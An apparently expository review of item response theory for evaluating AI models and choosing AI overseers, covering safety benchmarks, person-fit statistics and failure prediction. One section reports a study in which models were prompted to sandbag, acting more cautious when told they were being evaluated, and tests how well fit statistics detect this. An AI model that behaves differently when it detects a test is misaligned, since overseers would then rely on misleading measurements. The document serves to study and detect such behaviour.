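In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 items. A "right" answer was the one the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one that looks harmful, or telling the truth. Ability (θ) in this study is therefore closer to a tendency than a skill.

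The calibration excluded every item on which all the models had the same result and every item that had no answers, leaving 5,067 items. It therefore has no difficulty value for the items that every model passed, even if a later model fails one.

The team fitted the two-parameter formula separately to each benchmark. The simpler Rasch formula didn't suit the data, because discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items in the same benchmark. Adding a guessing term helped only on HarmBench, possibly because the model that scored the answers was lenient on some items.

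With thousands of items and fewer than 200 models, this kind of fit is unstable. If the stronger models all pass an item and the weaker ones all fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore regularised the fit by penalising extreme values. To test this, they split the models at random into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 most discriminating items from the first. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items kept 28% of their discrimination in the second half without the penalty and 68% with it. On HarmBench, a similar set, they kept 38% without the penalty and 76% with it.

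That is a large improvement, but about a third of the apparent discrimination on AdvBench still disappeared when the models changed. That loss affects person-fit statistics because discrimination helps determine how surprising each answer is.

### Three abilities

The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could produce the correlations between scores. For the 134 models with a valid score on every item, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two factors 69% and three factors 77%.

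| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, plus OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.77 and −0.67, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01). A company choosing an overseer therefore learns very little about a model's truthfulness from how strictly the model refuses harmful requests.

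The factor names are only loose labels. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three, but the evidence against a single "safety" ability is much stronger.

This makes an average over all eight benchmarks hard to interpret, because OR-Bench-Hard partly cancels the others. When the team estimated that average from 25 random items, the resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.65 with the full ranking. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method of choosing better items produced.

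### An audit with cautious models

Sandbagging usually means underperforming on purpose, but in this study it meant being extra cautious, which raises a safety score. A model that does this could look safer in a test than it is in use. An overseer could similarly look more reliable than it is by checking work more carefully when it detects a test.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 HarmBench items. They used a system prompt to tell the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item (uniform), only to the kind of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered). They also wrote the prompt in three versions, which gave the model a plain instruction, a persona, or an incentive.

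The blind test for sandbagging used only the model's answers and the fitted item properties, with no earlier results from the same model. The team set the cutoff to flag 10% of 171 models that had not been told to sandbag. The table shows how many runs l_z flagged.

| Version of the prompt | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
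| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 28 of 31 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The statistic clearly detects the two selective kinds, although the samples are small. If the 31 targeted runs were independent, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 75% and 97%. A shorter, 100-item test did about as well with the plain prompt, flagging all 11 targeted runs and one of the 11 uniform ones.

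A false-positive rate of 10% is high if few models sandbag. Suppose ten models in 1,000 sandbag selectively. At the detection rate for targeted runs, l_z would flag nine of them, but it would also flag 99 of the other 990, so only one flag in 12 would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a model again, as the researchers describe it, but does not establish that the model sandbagged.

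The cutoff was −0.87. A standard normal distribution would put it at −1.28, so using the normal curve would have flagged fewer models. This fits Sinharay's point that l_z does not follow that distribution when testers have to estimate ability. Taking the cutoff from real models avoids the problem but assumes that those models were behaving ordinarily. The formula has a similar weakness because, as *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* points out, testers usually calibrate it on data that include the misfitting test-takers. If some of the 171 models already behaved unusually in tests, both the cutoff and the formula would partly treat that behaviour as normal.

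### Why a uniform change looks like a different ability

The two-parameter formula explains the low detection rate for uniform sandbagging. Suppose an instruction makes a model more cautious by the same amount, δ, on every item. Its chance of a safe answer changes from σ(a(θ − b)) to

σ(a(θ + δ − b)),

which is exactly the chance for an ordinary model with an ability of θ + δ. The estimated ability rises by about δ. Since l_z compares the answers with the formula's predictions at the new estimate, it finds nothing unusual. If the instruction affects only some of the items, those items point to one ability and the rest to another, and no single estimate fits both.

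The table shows this for a hypothetical test with ten items at each of six difficulties, all with a discrimination of 1. It gives the number of safe answers out of ten at each difficulty. In the last row, the model is more cautious about only one kind of harm, which happens to include all the items with difficulty 1.5.

| Difficulty b | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Estimated θ | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
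| Ordinary behaviour | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| More cautious on every item | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| More cautious on one kind of harm | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | −2.9 |

The second row has the largest change in behaviour but a normal l_z. Real prompts are unlikely to shift every item equally, which may be why l_z still detected a third of the uniform runs. Seven of those 11 detections came from the incentive prompt, so its effect may have been more uneven than that of the other prompts.

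### Comparing a model with its own past

A uniform change is easy to see if the tester knows how the model used to behave. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging raised ability by a median of 1.69, compared with only 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed. Together, the two tests detected 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

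The combination's false-positive rate must be at least 10%, the rate for l_z alone. The combination also needs an earlier estimate that reflects the model's ordinary behaviour, and a company choosing a new overseer may not have one.

An ability estimate may also change because the provider has replaced or updated the model behind the same name. To check for this, the researchers compared answers item by item with stored answers from the original model. They tested 16 models offered online on 500 items each and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models among them. Two entries in the catalogue appeared to be the same model. In another case, a model's answers on TruthfulQA differed from its answers two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when repeated sampling would have produced a difference of about 2%. If a company rents its overseer from a provider, the capability profile it measured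 may no longer describe the model it is using.

The audit's most important limitation, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge, is that they prompted the models to sandbag rather than training them to. They expect that models that scheme without being told to could be harder to catch. The detection rates therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it would succeed against a model that was trying to mislead its testers.

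### Improbable successes on medical questions

In the other main study, *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice medical questions to 71 models without telling them to behave oddly. GPT-5 was the strongest model. The researchers took 100 questions on each of 11 topics from the US medical licensing examination, then used factor analysis to remove questions that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic. This left 645 of the 1,100 questions.

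They fitted the two-parameter formula to each topic separately. As a check, they estimated each question's properties from 57 models' answers and used those estimates to predict some of the other 14 models' answers. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time after they removed the questions that fit poorly, compared with 81.2% when they used all 1,100 questions. These figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as predicting that a model will pass whatever most other models pass. Removing the poorly fitting questions may also have removed some of the evidence of unusual patterns.

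Luo and colleagues measured person fit with Zh, a version of l_z, and flagged values below −1.96. Testing 71 models on 11 topics gives 781 values, about 20 of which would be flagged by chance under a normal distribution. The researchers plotted the flagged cases but didn't report how many there were, so we can't tell how far the total exceeds 20. Flagged cases occurred at every level of ability but were more common among weak models.

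Many of the weak models that Zh flagged had improbable successes. When a model with an ability below −1 correctly answered three or more very hard questions on a topic (questions that fewer than 20% of the models got right), its Zh value was usually below the cutoff. Luo and colleagues call this format brittleness and suggest that such models respond to the surface form of a question, but don't settle the cause for any particular model.

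Guessing is a simpler explanation for some of the improbable successes of weak models on multiple-choice tests. The two-parameter formula doesn't account for guessing, so it predicts that a model with an ability of −2 has a 1.8% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1. A model that picks one of four options at random has a 25% chance, which is better than the models as a group did on these questions. On ten such questions, a guessing model would get at least three right about 47% of the time, while the formula predicts this less than once in 1,000 tries.

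These flags matter little for choosing an overseer, since no one would pick such a weak model. A strong model that fails easy questions is more worrying, and Codex Mini may be an example. It ranked third of the 71 models in the study, but got only 88.5% of the "extremely easy" questions right, compared with 98.1% of the "easy" ones. GPT-5 did steadily worse as the questions got harder.

However, 12 of the 20 best models did better in at least one tier of difficulty than in the next easier tier, and a few of these rises were half a percentage point or less. Differences in discrimination between questions can also produce such rises without any misfit. Before concluding that Codex Mini had a gap in its medical knowledge, a tester would need to read the easy questions it failed and check their answer keys.

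### Answers that are too predictable

A model's answers can also be more regular than a formula predicts. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-120b play 1,300 Korean adults and answer 14 survey questions about their digital skills. They compared its answers with a Rasch scale based on 6,245 real people. On 12 of the 14 questions, infit was below 0.70, which means the answers were more predictable than the scale implied. The simulated adults almost never chose the lowest rating, whereas real people chose it in 14% to 22% of their answers. A test that detects only surprising patterns would not flag such answers, even though they misrepresented the people they were meant to imitate.

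### Does misfit predict a poor overseer?

Both main studies treat the model as a test-taker and examine whether its score is a valid measure of its ability. An overseer's quality depends instead on how many errors it misses. A weak model can fit the formula perfectly and still miss most errors, and a model flagged because it was unusually careful on some items might be an excellent checker. To find out whether misfit is a useful warning, researchers would have to measure person fit in a group of models and compare it with how many errors each model misses when checking other models' work.

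The closest study is *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). It had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries on four qualities and compared their ratings with those of eight people. It used an extended Rasch model that accounts for the quality of each summary, the strictness of each rater, and how hard it is to score highly on each quality. A gap between a rating and the Rasch model's prediction is a sign that the case was hard to judge.

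Models and people agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all about which cases were hard to judge (0.15). The biggest difference was on consistency, or whether the source article supports the summary's claims. By the study's measure, 75% of these cases were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. This gap is worrying because checking claims against a source is a large part of an overseer's job. However, the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and leading models may do better.

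Cong and colleagues also calculated infit and outfit for every rater, and their main findings held when they left out the raters with unusual values. They did not test whether those raters agreed less with people. The correlation of 0.37 stayed the same only because they kept the original quality estimates, so it is not evidence about whether misfitting models are worse judges.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models can tell when they are wrong. Cacioli asked 20 models 452 two-option questions and let them keep or withdraw each answer. Fifteen models were measurably more likely to withdraw wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, and its withdrawals had no relation to whether it was right. But only six of the 20 models reliably received the same verdict when Cacioli used half the questions, partly because strong models make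 too few errors to judge.

The results also didn't carry over to another test. Across 20 models, how well a model's withdrawals tracked its mistakes was almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with how well its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A sample this small could miss a moderate correlation, and the two tests used different ways of asking for confidence. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an unusual pattern on one test will predict behaviour on a different task.

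An earlier version of the same paper wrongly reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This happened because the scoring software had recorded a confident error in 71 cases where the model had declined to answer. Cacioli corrected this in November 2026.

Other researchers apply item response theory to models that judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a judge's ratings of the same work under several wordings of its instructions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, analysed how nine models rated hate speech and found that the models differed from human raters in severity and in how much the order of the questions affected them. This work is closer to what a company needs to know about an overseer, because it tests models on judging rather than on exam questions.

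Consistent judgements can still be wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting four things about a judge, but only one describes the judge directly, namely how often it accepts bad work and rejects good work on cases where the right verdict is already known.

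## Does a misfit show a flaw in the model or in the difficulty scale?

A misfit can come from a flaw in the model, a flaw in the difficulty scale, or a wrong answer key, and the statistic looks the same in all three cases. Whether a failure counts as surprising depends on whose answers set the difficulties. If testers fit the scale to models' answers, a weakness that all models share makes an item count as "hard", and no model gets flagged for it. If they fit it to people's answers, they may flag almost every model. Adding a second ability to the formula can remove the misfit, but a formula with enough abilities can make any pattern of answers look normal.

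### One failure on two scales

Suppose 90% of people but only 20% of models correctly count the objects in a picture. The table places this item on both scales using the formula b = ln((1 − p)/p), then shows what happens when a model gets the item wrong. For simplicity, the model has an ability of 2 on both scales.

| Scale fitted to | Difficulty b | Predicted chance of success | What the failure adds to the outfit sum |
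|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2.2 | 98.5% | 66.5 |
| Models | 1.4 | 65% | 1.8 |

The choice of difficulty scale can also change whether a whole answer pattern counts as a misfit. Suppose the ten items that people find easiest on a 60-item test are all counting items, and a model fails those ten, solves the next 30 and fails the last 20. On the human difficulty scale, its answers contain 300 Guttman errors, because each of the ten failures on easier items pairs with each of the 30 successes on harder ones. If most other models fail the counting items too, those items move to the hard end of a scale fitted to models, and the same answers contain no Guttman errors.

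The human scale shows failures that a manager would not expect, but it can't help choose between candidates that all fail the same items. The model scale shows when a model behaves unlike other models, which is what a tester looking for sandbagging needs. But it misses weaknesses that all models share, which is a more serious limitation for oversight because the overseer and the worker probably both have them.

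In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how a fitted scale absorbs shared failures in real data. They fitted a formula with one ability for each model and one difficulty for each item, and subtracted its predictions from the models' results. They measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty explain.

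When the researchers fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the correlations between those models shrank to the level of noise. The correlations reappeared as they added other companies' models to the fit, even though the OpenAI models' answers had not changed. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simple type of machine-learning model, that the researchers had trained to predict people's incomes and expected to make similar errors.

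A more varied set of models therefore makes shared weaknesses easier to see. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items, used 114 models chosen so that no two had answer patterns correlated at 0.8 or above. But a varied set only helps reveal weaknesses that some of the models lack. If every available model miscounts, only a comparison with people or with the correct method of counting will show that the item is elementary.

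### How different are the two scales?

Skills such as vision and logic may rank in opposite orders of difficulty for people and models, and the two difficulty scales also differ within individual benchmarks. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch formula to estimate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks, with answers from more than 4,000 models on each. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with these difficulty estimates. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of contest mathematics problems. For the number of reasoning steps, the correlation was 0.49 on school mathematics and −0.08 on the contest problems.

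Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, also did worse as the fitted difficulty rose, so the fitted difficulties were not just noise. The human side of the comparison is weaker because none of its measures records how often people get a question right.

In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) trained three small, older language models to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Features such as sentence length and rare words barely predicted which pairs the models found hard to learn. Disagreement among people about the answer was a much better predictor. Kordi and colleagues might therefore have found closer agreement with access to people's answers.

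Even so, agreement is far from perfect where better human data exist, and the Spelling Bee study found only a modest link. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and difficulties fitted to 35 models. With only the 11 Qwen models, it was 0.28.

A tester who wants a human difficulty scale has to collect answers from people instead of asking a model to guess how hard they would find each item. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested such guesses on medical licensing and SAT questions, among others, and found that the models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the real difficulty. GPT-5 was too optimistic about students even when told to answer as a weak student.

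### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares an item's difficulty in two groups after allowing for any difference in their overall ability. The shift is

Δb = b(second group) − b(first group).

Before subtracting, the tester has to line up the two scales using anchor items, which are assumed to be equally hard for both groups. Without anchors, a group's low score could mean either that the group is less able or that the items are harder for it.

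*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies this method to translated tests. The same 103 models took a version of MMLU, the broad knowledge test, in English and six other languages, and each language version serves as a group. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. The table shows how the remaining items compared with their English versions.

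| Language | Items with a significant shift | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

A shift of 1 changes a 50% chance of success to 27% or 73%, depending on its direction. The average shift for Swahili changes a 50% chance to 6% or 94%. On a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages other than English, 34% to 63% of the tested items shifted.

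These percentages leave out the anchors, so they overstate the share of the whole test that shifted. If no anchors shifted, the figure for Spanish would be about 16%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and leading models may well handle translation better. Still, a company that tests an overseer in English and then has it review reports in Swahili should not assume that the items it found easy in English will also be easy in Swahili.

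The same method could compare people with models, but the result would depend on the anchors. In the counting example, the item is 3.6 units harder on the model scale than on the human one. Suppose a set of logic items has the same difficulty on both scales. If the tester uses the logic items as anchors, the counting item is 3.6 units harder for models. If the tester uses the counting item as the anchor instead, the logic items are 3.6 units easier for models. Both descriptions fit the answers equally well.

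The statistics therefore can't show whether models are unusually bad at counting or unusually good at logic. When choosing an overseer, it makes sense to anchor the difficulty scale on skills that people and models clearly both have, and to check whether the conclusion holds with different anchor skills.

### How a second ability removes the misfit

Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities instead of one. With two abilities, a common version is

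P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each, and d is higher for easier items.

Suppose the model that miscounted has a reasoning ability of 2 and a counting ability of −3. The item depends only on counting, so a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 1, and d is 2.2, which matches the item's difficulty for people. The predicted chance of success is σ(−0.8), or 31%, instead of 98.5%. The failure is now unsurprising given the model's low counting ability, so a person-fit statistic based on this formula would barely register a misfit.

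This describes the model better, but the model still miscounts. Anyone who uses such a formula has to read the separate ability scores, because a normal person-fit value no longer shows whether the model has a weak skill.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. Suppose that reviewing a chart depends equally on reasoning and counting, with a₁ and a₂ both 1 and d equal to 0. The formula gives this model a 27% chance of success. If the review needs both skills at once, multiplying the chance of reasoning correctly, σ(2), by the chance of counting correctly, σ(−3), is more sensible and gives about 4%. A tester who uses the additive formula for such a job could badly overrate an overseer that reasons well but reads charts poorly.

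In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the American AI research institute Ai2 fitted a multidimensional item response theory model to the answers of 100 AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

Some benchmarks turned out not to measure what their labels suggest. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually count it as a safety benchmark. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety (−0.06). One question is about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi, and a model can fail it by losing track of who is who. A tester with a single safety scale might mistake that misreading for odd behaviour by an otherwise safe model.

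BenchMIRT was 79% accurate at predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a method that expected each model to do equally well on every question in a benchmark. This doesn't show that two abilities predict better than one, because the simpler method ignores the difficulty of individual questions. A formula with one ability and a difficulty for each question might have closed much of the gap.

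The number of abilities found also depends on the benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed only safety benchmarks and favoured three factors. Ai2 added reasoning benchmarks and found one safety dimension. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities, and that its models all date from March 2025 or earlier.

### The case for one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula, which applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

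expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has a capability of 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, D is about 145 and α is 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. Epoch AI estimates difficulty only from models' scores, so a benchmark on which models score poorly counts as hard even if most people find it easy.

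The argument for using one number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, while the general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40% to 60%.

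Part of this agreement exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. To check how much, Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. One factor then explained 77% of the variation in scores, down from 90%, so most of the agreement remained.

One scale is therefore enough for many purposes, such as tracking progress or making a shortlist of strong models. Ai2 found that a plain average ranked models on unseen questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. A single scale can also show some unevenness. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better at mathematics than you would expect from its other results.

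There is less agreement about what the general factor is. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it is largely a proxy for model size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce much the same benchmark scores.

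Epoch AI cites a second, much weaker pattern in its data as slight evidence for separate abilities. Claude models of the time were relatively good at tasks that involve acting on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If abilities are separate, a strong general score is weak evidence that a model has an elementary skill no developer has worked on. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

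### The case for several

A single ability scale fits people especially poorly. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI but are close to guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single ability score can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other.

In September 2026, a group outside Epoch AI extended the index to four skills to deal with this. It treated nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. It estimated that the best models had passed every human level in scientific knowledge and reasoning, roughly matched skilled generalists at long computer tasks, and were probably better than average people but worse than experts at abstract puzzles. The fourth skill was measured with older question-answering tests that the newest models had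 not taken.

The extension predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did, which is evidence for more than one ability. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of skills. To get one answer, the group had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, so the exact positions of people on these scales are uncertain.

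Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, go further and drop the fixed list of skills. They represent every question and every model as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The direction of a question's arrow represents its topic, and the length represents its difficulty. The chance of a right answer is

P = σ(m − ‖q‖),

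where ‖q‖ is the length of the question's arrow and m is how far the model's arrow extends in the same direction.

If a model's arrow extends 4 units in the direction of logic and 1 unit in the direction of counting, its chance of correctly answering a logic question of length 2 is σ(4 − 2), or 88%. Its chance on a counting question of length 1 is σ(1 − 1), or 50%. The model does worse on the easier question, but this is not a misfit, because the two questions point in different directions.

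To argue that such a formula is necessary, Yao and colleagues fitted the ordinary two-parameter formula to the results of 112 models on ten benchmarks. Many items had a discrimination near or below zero, so better models were no more likely to solve them. The formula also predicted that the models would be nearly unanimous on more than 40% of the items, but they were nearly unanimous on only 2.7%. These are clear signs of a poor fit, although wrong answer keys and unstable estimates of discrimination could explain some of the misfit.

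Their other argument is weaker, because item response theory predicts only probabilities. They point out that stronger models often fail questions that weaker models solve, and say this should hardly ever happen if all the models could be ranked by one ability. But on the six example items used earlier, a model with ability 1 would fail about 17% of the questions that a model with ability 0 had solved, even if the Rasch formula were exactly right.

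Krakauer's evidence of specialisation needs similar care. After Krakauer removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, the correlations between the residual scores averaged −0.24. This average isn't evidence that models trade one skill for another, because the factor weights the benchmarks almost equally, and removing such a factor produces an average of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Contest mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with coding (0.53).

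### When has an extra ability earned its place?

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different data. The case for one ability rests mainly on benchmark averages, in which rare failures nearly disappear. A model that fails all ten counting items in a benchmark of 1,000 loses one percentage point. A general factor could explain almost all the variation between benchmark scores and still be no help in predicting results on those ten items. An overseer's elementary failures are similarly rare, so a single index that fits benchmark scores well gives little reassurance about them.

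However, adding more abilities always makes the existing answers easier to fit. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement between models, some set of hidden item properties makes the models look independent. For example, a tester could assign a separate item type to each possible combination of successes and failures, which gives eight types for three models and 2^m for m models. This scheme fits perfectly but explains nothing, because the tester learns an item's type only by seeing which models fail it.

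An extra ability should therefore have to predict answers that were not used to create it. To justify a separate counting ability, a tester could estimate it from one set of pictures, then check whether it predicts failures on new pictures better than general ability alone does. Both formulas should include item difficulties, and the check should include some models that were not used in the estimate. Kearns ran a similar test and found that separating model size from capabilities improved predictions on benchmarks left out of the fit. Neither that test nor the four-skill extension separately analyzed rare failures on elementary items.

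Humanity's First Exam gives some reason to expect a modest result, because a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted whether it would fail the variants. If that holds for counting in general, a low counting score would give a company reason to keep its overseer away from charts, but the company couldn't tell from the score which charts the overseer would misread.

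## Can a model's failure on a given task be predicted in advance?

Researchers can predict fairly well which tasks are likely to be too hard for a model, even on benchmarks that are new to the predictor. They are much worse at predicting which easy tasks the model will fail. Asking the model doesn't help much, because models can identify the very hardest problems but otherwise predict poorly which ones they will solve.

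Predicting failures matters because people can work around a weakness they can foresee. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but they occur at random. The first is safer because a person can take over after dark.

### Rating what a task demands

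The most thorough attempt at such predictions is ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, according to what it demands of whoever answers it.

Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, for example of the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

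Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could succeed at each level as at the level below. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

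GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the written scales, because rating them by hand would have taken too long. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples themselves and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

These ratings don't depend on which models have taken the test, so they avoid a problem with fitted difficulty scales, which count an elementary item as hard if every model fails it. But the ratings are based on judgements about what people would find hard rather than on how often people succeed. A model may also fail a question for a reason that none of the rating scales covers.

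### Reading ability off a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by level and plot the share that the model gets right. A question that needs little science might still be hard because it needs a lot of logic, so at each level they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a falling logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which its chance of success crosses one half. (Strictly, they use the area under the curve, like the capability Ψ described earlier, which gives the same number when the curve starts near 100%.)

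For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of 3,785 natural-science questions correctly, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

A model with an ability of 4.3 may still fail some questions below that level. The filtering left no natural-science questions at level 0 or 1, so the curve is extrapolated there. The fitted curve also can't rise as questions get harder. If a model did worse at level 2 than at level 3, the plotted points would show the dip but the curve would smooth it away. The 18 abilities can therefore show weakness in a whole skill, but not a gap among the easy questions within one.

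### How well do the ratings predict success?

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to use a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text: a random forest given the average of the words' numerical representations, and a small Llama model fine-tuned to make the same estimate.

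The table shows the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The figures are averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Word averages | Fine-tuned Llama |
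|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar benchmarks, the ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model did, though they took far fewer resources to use. They were better at predicting success on new benchmarks, where their probabilities were also more realistic, differing from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

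Still, an AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor ranks about one pair in four the wrong way round. The predictor also did worse on the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, for which its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar benchmarks to 0.71 on new ones, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions. Adding such questions should help predict failures on hard tasks but would do little to help predict failures on easy ones.

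The data are even less informative about elementary failures because of how the team selected the questions. It excluded benchmarks on which leading models scored 75% or more. It also removed the 16% of questions that GPT-4o gave the lowest rating for answer-key accuracy, clarity or objectivity. If GPT-4o was confidently wrong about an easy question, it may well have rated the answer key as inaccurate. A researcher who reviewed 50 of the keys it had rejected agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and was unsure about the rest. The questions are also all text, whereas most elementary errors by current models involve pictures.

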